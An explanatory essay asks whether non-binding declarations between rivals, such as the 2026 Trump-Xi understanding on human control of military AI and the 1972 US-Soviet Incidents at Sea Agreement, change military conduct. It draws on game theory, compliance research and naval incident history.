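# Do minimal non-binding declarations between rivals change how they use military technology?

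## What is a minimal declaration between rivals, and what could it change?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

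A minimal declaration is a short statement of restraint, procedure or openness between rivals that gives neither side a right to inspect the other and sets no penalty for breaking it. Rivals have made such declarations for decades about warships that meet at sea, satellites, nuclear tests and hacking.

In its pure form, a minimal declaration is non-binding, meaning that it creates no obligation under international law, so a breach is a political matter and not a legal one. It provides for no inspections, so for verification (checking whether the other side keeps its word) each government has only its own radars, satellites and spies. It also names no penalty. In 2014 the American and Chinese militaries signed a memorandum on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. MarineLink quoted Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in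 Washington, as saying that an aggressive operator could ignore the rules and cause an accident, and that the text set out no consequence for that. A minimal declaration usually doesn't limit forces either, so both sides may own as many ships and missiles after it as before.

These gaps separate such texts from arms control. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed out that neither step would restrain AI innovation or shift the balance of AI power, and that neither came with enforcement or verification. Lonergan prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which make a rival's military activity easier to understand or predict without limiting its forces. Lonergan also defines such measures as voluntary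 and non-binding, which is narrower than common usage. For example, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on security policy, counts the legally binding Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union as a confidence-building measure.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement is also hard to classify, because it has the legal form of a binding agreement but otherwise belongs with minimal declarations. Washington and Moscow brought it into force on the day they signed it, according to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* is number 7379 in the department's series of treaties and other international acts. Yet the provisions that the Federation of American Scientists lists cover maneuvers, signals, advance notices and a yearly meeting, and include no inspections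 or sanctions. By contrast, the U.S. Navy describes the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies endorsed in 2014, as not legally binding, and the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space wrote that its space debris guidelines "are not legally binding under international law". In practice, though, an American admiral could respond to a Soviet breach of the 1972 agreement in much the same way as an admiral can respond to a Chinese breach of the code, mostly by complaining.

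*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2017) makes this point more generally. Agreements differ in whether they are binding or expressly non-binding, whether they require deep policy changes or confirm what states already do, and whether they set up bodies to monitor and punish violations or have no review at all. These features vary separately, so a binding text may not be demanding, and nobody may check whether states comply with it.

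### From a statement to a treaty

A unilateral statement, in which one government announces what it will or will not do, is among the loosest legal forms. A common example is a moratorium, a declared pause in some activity, such as a kind of weapons test, that the declaring state can end at will. A joint statement commits two or more governments to the same words. Summits often produce something looser than a joint statement, a pair of separate readouts that overlap only in part. After the Shenzhen meeting, for instance, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

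A voluntary code is more detailed than a statement but no more binding. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft of the 2014 naval code, obtained by Reuters, as a handbook with green, yellow and red flares for different situations and a list of English terms for crews to use. The debris guidelines are worded more softly. COPUOS asks states to apply them voluntarily and "to the greatest extent feasible", and accepts that there will be exceptions.

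The next form, the executive agreement, is the first that creates a legal obligation. In American usage, it is an agreement that binds the United States internationally but that the president makes without the treaty procedure, which requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) note in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* that the US Constitution contains no other procedure for making international agreements. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect on the day it was signed, which left no time for a Senate vote, so in American terms it is an executive agreement. The last form is a treaty in the constitutional sense.

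The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that works to clarify international law, is trying to distinguish binding agreements from non-binding ones. In May 2026 its drafting committee provisionally adopted a definition, which its chair set out in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife 2026). The definition covers a written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. It excludes unilateral statements, since an agreement needs at least two parties. It could apply to a spoken understanding between presidents only by analogy, which the committee left for its commentary.

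The words "as such" matter because, according to Fife, a non-binding text may still have legal relevance, for example as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have signed. Fife also notes that its participants remain subject to the rest of international law. At sea, for example, the 1972 agreement's duty to stay "well clear" relies on the international collision regulations, as Raynova (2016) shows in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. A captain who ignores the voluntary code of 2014 may still be breaking those regulations.

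A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Some governments keep the word "agreement" for treaties and call everything else an "arrangement" or "instrument", while others use it loosely. Two participants can even disagree about whether the same document binds them, and the Commission's commentary is to address such cases.

### What a declaration can be about

For military technology, what a declaration covers matters more than its legal form. It can address how forces behave when they meet. The 1972 agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance. A declaration can also address what states tell each other. The same agreement normally calls for three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and the AI channel reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*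 (2026) is a recent plan of this type. It can address how a state tests or disposes of its equipment, as the debris guidelines do for satellites and rocket stages. Finally, it can address which weapons a state builds or uses, as a pledge to withdraw a class of missile does, although minimal declarations generally leave forces unchanged.

Only some of these measures change military technology itself. If every ship, missile and satellite stays the same and only the crews' orders differ, the declaration has changed only how a state handles its technology. Notices, hotlines and rules for encounters are all of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the 1972 agreement does not directly affect "the size, weaponry, or force structure of the parties". The agreement can still matter, because a collision between two warships can start a crisis whatever the ships are armed with.

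A promise not to build a weapon, or to scrap one, changes what technology a state has, while a promise not to use a weapon changes only how the state handles it. The weapon stays in the arsenal, and a later government can quickly lift the restriction.

Testing and disposal lie in between. The debris guidelines apply to mission planning and newly designed spacecraft, and to existing ones only "if possible". Engineers must plan before launch for how to bring a satellite down at the end of its life, perhaps by setting fuel aside, so a rule about disposal also slightly affects design. A pause in tests leaves existing weapons in place but makes new ones harder to develop and trust.

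Human control, the subject of the Shenzhen understanding, is harder to classify as handling or technology. The term means that a person, not an AI system, takes a given military decision, though governments and experts dispute what that requires. It is handling if it is a standing order to commanders, and technology if engineers build the weapon so that it cannot fire without a person's command. On an uncrewed system (a ship, aircraft or vehicle with nobody on board, whether remotely piloted or autonomous), the order alone may not be enough, because somebody has to design the link through which the person decides. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* similarly separates technical from use-based causes of military crises involving AI. Bessent told CNBC that the systems "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which could describe either a design requirement or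 a rule of command.

### Norm, channel or cover

Suppose that a declaration exists and its subject is clear. It can then have three sorts of result, apart from none at all.

A minimal declaration can create a norm, a shared expectation of proper conduct that states follow or feel they must excuse themselves for breaking. Suppose a pilot flies dangerously low over a rival's destroyer, and the pilot's government blames the weather or the destroyer. The government has broken the rule, but its excuse shows that it accepts there is one. If it instead claimed the right to fly as low as it liked, that would show that no norm exists or that the government rejects the existing one.

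A minimal declaration can open an information channel, a standing way for rivals to notify each other, ask questions or explain their actions. Under the 1972 agreement, naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. Such a channel can be useful even if neither side behaves any better, because each learns sooner what the other did and what the other says it intended.

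A declaration can also serve as cover, when a government uses it to gain credit or deflect pressure without changing its conduct. For example, a government might pledge to keep humans in control of its weapons, win praise for the pledge at a summit, and then buy the weapons it had already planned to buy.

One declaration can have more than one of these effects. The 1972 agreement contains both rules of maneuver and an annual meeting, and either could fail while the other worked. The effects can also differ between the two parties, for example if one navy retrains its captains and the other ignores the document. A declaration that starts as cover may not remain so, because a rival can later quote it against the party that made it.

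States tend to promise what they already meant to do. This is called a selection effect, and it makes compliance look like influence, so good compliance does not prove that a norm is affecting conduct. Raustiala's agreements that simply ratify existing practice are an example, since every party complies without changing what it does. Cover and selection are easy to confuse because the declaration leaves conduct unchanged in both, but they differ in the compliance record afterwards, which looks excellent in the case of selection.

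### Why governments choose informal texts

In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) describe a long decline in treaties as American presidents turned to executive agreements, and they find that non-binding agreements now increasingly overshadow both. They write that many of the most consequential recent US agreements are wholly or largely non-binding.

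The most obvious attraction of non-binding declarations is that nobody has to ratify them. A US president who cannot get two thirds of the Senate to support a treaty can still issue a joint statement. Hathaway argues in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that the harder a country makes it to conclude binding agreements, the more its negotiators will turn to non-binding ones. Foreign partners sometimes ask for non-binding agreements themselves. Skipping ratification also saves time, and Hathaway suggests that non-binding texts may therefore suit fast-moving technology.

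A second attraction is secrecy, which probably matters more for military subjects than for trade or climate. The American rules for binding agreements traditionally did not apply to non-binding ones, so the executive branch did not collect them centrally or report them systematically to Congress, as Bradley and colleagues found. A recent law requires officials to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress within the month after concluding them and publish them within 120 days of their taking effect, unless the text is classified or another exception applies. But Hathaway notes that the law exempts non-binding agreements made by the Defense Department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies. A code that admirals settle among themselves can therefore stay secret. When the Pacific navies endorsed theirs in 2014, they did not release the final version, so gCaptain had to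 rely on the leaked draft.

A state can also leave a non-binding arrangement, or quietly stop following it, without facing a legal claim. Officials sometimes present this as a strength. The same gCaptain report included the view that the code's lack of "legal teeth" would not be a problem and would allow "the Chinese and the other countries more flexibility".

The rival has the same flexibility, which is a reason to prefer a binding text. According to Hathaway, a binding text offers negotiators a clearer signal of commitment, predictability, and heavier consequences for breach, both in lost reputation and in penalties the other side imposes in return. These gains matter most to a state that has to give something up first and wait for its partner to follow. They matter less where both sides perform continuously, as when they exchange notices or keep their ships apart, because each can stop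 as soon as the other does. Such cases are often close to what theorists call a coordination problem, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. If Hathaway is right, informal texts should be better suited to governing how rivals handle military technology than to getting them to give any of it up.

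## Why would a rival keep a promise nobody enforces, and how could one tell that the promise mattered?

Suppose two captains from rival navies meet at sea, and each must choose whether to keep clear of the other's ship or press close. If both keep clear, each gets 3 points, because each can finish the day's work without risking a collision. If both press, each gets 1. If only one presses, that captain gets 2, and the other has to give way and gets 0. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to work out when a promise would change what the captains do. The table shows what one captain gets, and its last row raises the reward for pressing a ship that keeps clear from 2 to 4.

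| This captain's choice | The other keeps clear | The other presses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear | 3 | 0 |
| Press, weak temptation | 2 | 1 |
| Press, strong temptation | 4 | 1 |

### Captains who prefer restraint

When the temptation to press is weak, each captain does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination problem. Let p be the chance that the other captain keeps clear. Keeping clear earns 3p on average, and pressing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping clear is better only if 3p > 1 + p, which means p must exceed 1/2. A captain who puts p at 0.4 expects 1.2 points from keeping clear and 1.4 from pressing, and so presses. If a declaration raises p to 0.6, the captain expects 1.8 from keeping clear and 1.6 from pressing, and so keeps clear. The declaration can have this effect without inspections or threats, even if the two navies dislike each other as much as before.

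It is less obvious why words should raise p. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly change anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applies two tests to such messages. A message is self-committing if the speaker does best by acting on it once the listener believes it. "I will keep clear" passes this test, because a captain whose rival keeps clear gets 3 points by doing the same and only 2 by pressing. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The captain's promise fails this test, because a captain who secretly plans to press also wants the other ship to keep clear, which raises the payoff from pressing from 1 point to 2.

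The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that in games of this kind neither player learns anything from an agreement to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona, who played for money against changing, anonymous partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent a note stating an intended move. Both players cooperated in 86% of pairings with notes, compared with between 13% and 21% without them, depending on the payoffs. The notes increased cooperation even in the hardest version, where cooperating made sense only if a player was at least 87.5% sure that the partner would cooperate too.

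Two other results are less encouraging for declarations. When senders had to choose their move before writing the note, behavior came closer to Aumann's prediction. A government that settles its plans before making a promise is in much the same position. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages, as two governments do in a joint statement. Players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. Talk helped there too, but it usually did not get both players to cooperate.

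Navies that meet often also know how the other side behaved last time. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the effect of seeing another player's previous move with that of receiving a message. In its coordination game, the players' choices matched in 51% of meetings when they knew nothing about each other, in 67% when one player saw the other's previous move, and in 84% when one player sent a message. Unlike the captains, though, these players had nothing to gain by misleading each other.

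The same reasoning applies to weapons as to ships' maneuvers. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that almost certainly both prefer that neither acquire new weapons. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other will arm no matter what. This doubt makes each side a little more likely to arm, which gives the other more reason to arm, and without communication an arms race becomes certain. If the states can talk, and the chance of facing a rival bent on arming is small enough, there is an outcome in which the probability of a race is close to zero. Whether a declaration can do much therefore depends on whether the rival would arm out of fear or simply wants the weapon.

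### Captains who gain by pressing

Suppose pressing a ship that keeps clear is worth 4 points, perhaps because the captain gets a close look at new equipment. Pressing then earns 4p + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + 3p and is exactly 1 point more than keeping clear at every value of p. Even a captain who is certain the other will keep clear does better by pressing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

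When two players meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise should change nothing. In Charness's experiment, student senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, however, messages raised cooperation from 22% to 40%. Some people evidently keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it, but relying on that between armed rivals would be rash.

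If the captains expect to meet again, the calculation is different. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each side puts on the next meeting compared with the present one. Suppose that both keep clear until one side detects a breach, after which both press for good. A breach gains 1 point now, because the captain gets 4 instead of 3. If the other side detects it, the breach costs 2 points in every later meeting, because the captain gets 1 instead of 3. Those losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). If q is the chance that the other side detects the breach, restraint holds when

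q × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2qδ ≥ 1 − δ, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

For the promise to hold when detection is certain (q = 1), the weight on the future has to be at least 1/3. The minimum rises to 1/2 at q = 0.5 and to 0.83 at q = 0.1. A government that expects its rival to catch one breach in ten will therefore keep its word only if it cares nearly as much about the next meeting as about this one. A leader who is about to leave office or expects a war soon may not care that much about the next meeting.

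At sea, q can be below 1 even when a captain knows that another ship has come too close, because the government ashore has to judge whether the approach was deliberate, a mistake or a result of bad weather. A declaration can help by defining in advance what counts as a breach. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's study of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, makes the general point that rules help states "better identify when other actors renege". These rules can be precise without being legally binding, and Abbott and Snidal (2000) note in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer such mixed forms to law that is strict in every respect. A voluntary code that specifies distances and signals can make breaches easier to recognize than a treaty that requires only due regard.

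Compliance also depends on what the rule covers. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) discusses an example from commercial shipping. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was easier to check and also carried a heavier penalty, so the case can't separate the two effects, but both are in the direction the formula predicts. Promises about software are harder to sustain because a breach may leave nothing visible.

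The threat to press forever is harsher than necessary. If δ is 0.95 and detection is certain, pressing in return for one meeting is enough to cancel the gain from a breach. If q is 0.1, it takes six meetings. Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of tariff cuts with the same δ, where two rounds of retaliation could support a cut of 5%, but even endless retaliation could not support a cut above about 37%. The more a promise requires of the parties, the more retaliation is needed to support it. That retaliation may exist even if the text doesn't mention it, and *What's left out and why?* looks for such informal enforcement in agreements that lack the penalty clauses one would expect.

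The formula leaves out honest mistakes. If one side mistakes an accident for a breach, a strict policy of retaliation ends restraint needlessly. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote, warned that this can lead to repeated retaliation by both sides, which does far more harm than the original violation. An information channel lowers that risk because a government can ask what happened before it responds.

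The formula also shows only that restraint can last, not that it will begin. Two navies that press at every meeting have no reason to stop as long as each expects the other to continue, however much they value the future. Somebody has to propose the change. Farrell and Rabin compare this to a firm suggesting to its rival that both cut output to raise prices. The suggestion binds nobody, and the firm that makes it would like its rival to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own. Antitrust law still discourages such conversations, because experiments and common sense suggest that they can work.

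### Reputation, domestic audiences and orders

Breaking a promise can also make other countries, such as allies or trading partners, trust a government less. If that loss is worth 2 points, pressing a ship that keeps clear is worth 2 points instead of 4. The captains are then back in the first game, where a promise can change what they do even if they meet only once.

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states choose informal agreements partly to avoid staking their national reputation as visibly as they would in a treaty. By this reasoning, concern for reputation should give states only a weak reason to keep most minimal declarations, and the weakest reason to keep those that navies settle in private. Summit statements are a partial exception. Two presidents make them in front of the world's press, so a breach can embarrass a leader personally.

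Breaking a promise is politically harder for a government when legislators, journalists or officials at home can hold it to its word. Treaty ratification helps create this domestic audience. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) points out that to ratify a treaty, a government has to win over both people who like the policy and people who want to constrain it. A minimal declaration needs no ratification, so fewer people at home have a stake in it, and in a country without an opposition or a free press there may be hardly anyone to complain. Domestic pressure can also favor a breach. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders deliberately keep penalties in trade agreements low enough that they can break the rules when an important industry demands it. Governments may leave penalties out of security declarations for a similar reason, to keep room for their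 own exceptions.

The last way a declaration can matter is by changing orders and training. So far this section has treated the captain and the government as one player, but a government may want calm while a captain who hopes for promotion wants to look bold. A declaration gives the government an occasion to write restraint into standing orders. Its navy can then watch its own captains much more closely than it can watch a rival's, because it can read their logs and question their crews, and it can relieve them of command. A trained crew will also use familiar signals in a tense moment without working out what it would gain by pressing. Vaynman lists influence over actors inside a state among the ways institutions can improve compliance. Restraint of this kind doesn't require the rivals to trust each other, and it leaves evidence in manuals, exercises and reprimands. However, the same discipline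 would also make captains press if the government ordered them to.

### Promises that states would have kept anyway

These mechanisms could all explain why a state keeps an unenforced promise, but a simpler explanation is that the promise required nothing new, which is called a selection effect. Downs and colleagues made this point in response to scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties despite little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement was not very important. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds as few wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals as in one that has not, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States also choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

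Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, several famous agreements look shallow. The 1972 American-Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them.

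If Vaynman's theory is right, agreements without inspections should be most common where states were already likely to comply, which is a further reason to expect selection among minimal declarations. In this theory, monitoring is expensive and can reveal a state's weaknesses to its rival, so states accept it only when they seriously fear cheating. Where they already expect restraint from each other, they may do without a formal agreement, and when new doubts arise they add one with light exchanges of information. States that expect a rival to cheat sign nothing until a political change makes the rival harder to predict and a closely monitored deal becomes worth the risk.

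The main reply to the selection argument is that an agreement can attract states that mean to comply and also hold them to it later. Conditions change after a government signs, and one that has staked its reputation on complying will try harder than others to avoid a breach when tempted. Simmons and Hopkins make this case with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments to other countries. An earlier study by Simmons had found that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) corrected for selection and lowered the estimate to 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins respond that most of the difference came from other changes in the statistical model, and that correcting for selection alone lowers the estimate only from about 16 points to 13.

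This answer works well for treaties but poorly for minimal declarations, because it relies on the effort of ratification and the special weight of a legal promise, and a non-binding text has neither.

Simmons and Hopkins offer another reply, which does apply here. They argue that a state may change its conduct before it signs because it expects to be held to the agreement afterwards. Such changes would still be an effect of the promise. The cuts made before states ratified the Montreal Protocol could therefore be a result of the protocol, or they could have happened without it, and their date alone can't show which.

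The captains' first game suggests a third objection. Once both captains expect restraint, neither gains by pressing, so they give up nothing by complying and the record will look excellent. Yet if the declaration raised p from 0.4 to 0.6, it caused the change in behavior. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements are not bad in themselves, but they warn against assuming that the same method will work where a party can gain by cheating.

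### Tests for influence

How often states kept a promise is therefore weak evidence of its effect without an estimate of what they would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: the situation when the states signed and the trend before that. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose that dangerous encounters between two navies number 100, 80 and 64 in the three years before a declaration and 51 in the year after. Encounters fell by 13 from the last year before the declaration. But they had already been falling by a fifth each year, and a continuation of that trend would also have brought them to about 51, so by that baseline the declaration had no effect. Even a correct count can mislead, because a new channel may prompt crews to report incidents that they used to ignore.

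A break in the trend may also have another cause, such as better relations, a smaller budget, new equipment or a change of leader. Downs and colleagues hesitate to credit treaties with the deep missile and troop cuts they required at the end of the Cold War, because the Soviet political system was also ending. It can help to compare conduct the promise covers with conduct it doesn't. If a navy becomes more careful around every foreign ship, including those of countries that never joined the declaration, the declaration is probably not the reason.

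If a state keeps a promise when breaking it would bring a clear advantage, that is stronger evidence that the promise mattered, because neither selection nor cover explains such restraint very well. Finding no such cases proves less, since a promise that solves a coordination problem may never require a party to act against its own interests.

States can also obey the words of a declaration and shift the same activity to whatever the text leaves out. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based launchers but permitted more submarine missiles and did little to restrict improvements to missiles, so both sides could keep strengthening their nuclear forces while fully complying. To detect this kind of displacement, one has to look at the whole activity, not only the part the declaration names.

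Finally, a government's response to a breach can show whether the promise mattered. An excuse is some evidence of a norm, but a government can make one whether or not it intends to comply. The evidence is stronger if the government also disciplines the officer responsible or changes a procedure. If a state gives the same excuse every month and changes nothing, the rule has probably affected only what it says.

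The three possible effects of a declaration should leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Norm | Information channel | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | Conduct departs from it | Notices, calls and meetings increase, and conduct may stay the same | Conduct continues along it |
| Rival causes | The change survives worse relations | The rivals still use the channel when relations worsen | Any improvement follows politics, budgets or technology |
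| Cost | Restraint continues when a breach would pay | Each side gives information it would rather withhold | Restraint stops when it becomes costly |
| Uncovered conduct | Restraint often spreads to similar activities | No particular change | Activity moves to what the text omits |
| After a breach | Excuses, followed by correction | A prompt explanation to the rival | Denial or praise for the declaration, with no correction |

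The first two rows can't distinguish cover from a selection effect, but a state that is only doing what it already planned doesn't need to shift its activity elsewhere or explain breaches. Selection shows mainly when the state's interests change and its restraint disappears. Old declarations are therefore more informative than new ones, because their parties have had more time to want something the promise forbids.

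### Promises that lull one side

A promise can leave the side that believes it worse off than no promise would. Suppose a declaration persuades one captain in the weak-temptation game that p has risen to 0.6 when it is still 0.4. The captain keeps clear, expecting 1.8 points, but earns 1.2 on average, when pressing would have earned 1.4. A rival who breaks the promise gets 2 points if the other ship keeps clear, compared with 1 if it presses. In the strong-temptation game, the rival gets 4 points if the other ship keeps clear. A government that plans to break its promise therefore has good reason to sign, but it gains only if it is believed.

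At sea, one such mistake usually does limited damage, because the captain who has just had to give way knows it and can behave differently next time. Weapons programs are slower and easier to hide. Vaynman notes that a state that wrongly expects restraint and fails to match a rival's new weapon can end up worse off than if it had competed from the start. The danger grows with the time it takes to discover a breach and the time it then takes to catch up.

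Downs and colleagues' main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. They cite Robert Kaufman, who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly, and Emily Goldman, whose figures show that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States also broke the rules, with two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Kaufman argues that the United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. A treaty that voters like can make it awkward for officials to act even when they suspect a violation.

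The Washington treaty was binding. A non-binding declaration might cause less complacency because its weakness is obvious. It might also give officials less to cite when they seek money for a response. Showing that a minimal declaration made a state complacent would require evidence that the state cut back its surveillance, patrols or weapons programs because it trusted the promise. If the state kept watching and preparing as before, the promise may have been useless, but it did not leave the state exposed.

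## Did the Incidents at Sea Agreement make the American and Soviet navies safer?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 probably made encounters between American and Soviet ships safer. The evidence is weaker than the agreement's reputation as a model suggests, because nearly all of it comes from American officers and officials, and the main statistic for the improvement is hard to trace to its source.

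### Collisions and mock attacks before 1972

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes at the American aircraft carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water on its next attempt, killing the whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes nearly a decade of such incidents, in which aircraft flew low over ships, ships deliberately bumped each other, and Soviet forces staged mock attacks on American vessels. Commanders on both sides steered toward each other to see who would turn away first, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea*. In 1962 the American *Dewey* came within 50 yards of a Soviet destroyer escort that had steered straight at it. In 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with one of the Soviet warships it was trying to keep from disrupting flights on the carrier *Hornet*.

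The two navies were meeting more often because the Soviet fleet had moved into the open ocean. Until about 1960, according to *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012), most dangerous encounters were in the air, where American planes photographed and listened to Soviet defenses from the edge of Soviet territory and sometimes from inside it. By one account, the United States lost more than 200 airmen in these encounters. In the 1960s the danger shifted to the sea, as Soviet warships, spy ships, and fishing and merchant fleets began to operate far from home.

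The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the most important reason for the talks. Air incidents usually involved a few planes in known places, and ground controllers directed the pilots throughout. At sea, a collision could draw in other ships nearby before either government could stop it. The Soviet exercise Okean 70, which put more than 200 vessels to sea in 1970, made such escalation easier to imagine. During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders in Moscow worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for command.

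Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Each session took only nine days because naval officers kept the discussion practical, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972 during President Richard Nixon's summit in Moscow, four years after the crash near the *Essex*.

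### What the agreement asks of captains and pilots

Most of the agreement covers how ships and aircraft behave near each other. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the maneuvers of the other side's formation when they are near it. Formations must not maneuver in recognized traffic lanes. Captains must keep away from ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies, because those ships can't easily turn. Neither side may simulate an attack, launch objects toward a passing ship or shine a light on its bridge. Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

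Under the agreement, a surveillance ship may follow a warship as long as it does not endanger or "embarrass" the warship, a sailors' term for getting in its way. Both navies wanted to keep watching each other, so a ban on spying would have given each a reason to cheat.

Captains also need to tell each other what they are doing. The agreement therefore requires recognized international signals, and the navies later added their own. A 2008 U.S. Navy instruction, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a table of them. For example, "UY2" means that a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises, and "ZL3" means "your signal has been received but not understood". The advance notices of dangerous activities serve the same purpose.

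At the annual review, the two sides again discuss complaints that the naval attachés have passed on. The airline failed to deliver the Soviet delegation's luggage for the first review, in Washington in May 1973. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, the American Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel falsely answered that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, though he never understood why he said so. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that Alekseyev went around Washington praising Weinel's honesty. The review led to a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

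The agreement's omissions are as important as its rules. It does not limit the size or armament of the fleets. At American insistence, it also has no rules for submarines that meet other submarines, so it does not cover encounters in which neither crew can see the other. Nor does it specify distances in yards or meters. The Soviet Union wanted specific distances, but the United States preferred general rules of conduct. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that the Soviet Union gave way after being promised that the two sides could return to the question.

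A fixed limit of 500 yards is easier to check than a requirement to be cautious, because radar can show whether an aircraft came too close, while a pilot and a destroyer captain may never agree on whether a pass was cautious. But a pilot might treat a fixed limit as permission to fly right up to it, even in bad weather or during a crisis.

### The incident record

Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement took effect, the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year. The figures come from a 2009 article in *China Security* by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Pedrozo doesn't say who counted the incidents or what they counted. The count could include every complaint by either navy or only the cases American captains reported.

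Pedrozo also doesn't say which year had 100 incidents, which matters because the number was already fluctuating. Redden and Saunders describe a marked fall in incidents at sea from late 1968 through 1969, before the Soviet Union had agreed to talk, and then a rise in 1970. If the 100 incidents happened in 1970 or 1971, part of the later fall may have been a return to the 1969 level. Pedrozo's passage also contains at least one doubtful date, since it places the *Walker* collision in May 1968, while the Naval Institute places it in 1967.

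Other accounts also describe an improvement but give no yearly numbers. Winkler, the agreement's leading historian, says that incidents "dropped off substantially" during its first decade. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, President Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, as saying in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The 2008 instruction says the agreement greatly reduced friction. These judgments probably rest on the same American naval records, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem.

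Winkler's list can't easily fill the gap. Bogart's review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, which covers 1945 to 2016, mentions some 250 adversarial encounters. At 100 incidents a year, the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years. The list and the annual figure must use different definitions, and the list probably includes only the more serious cases.

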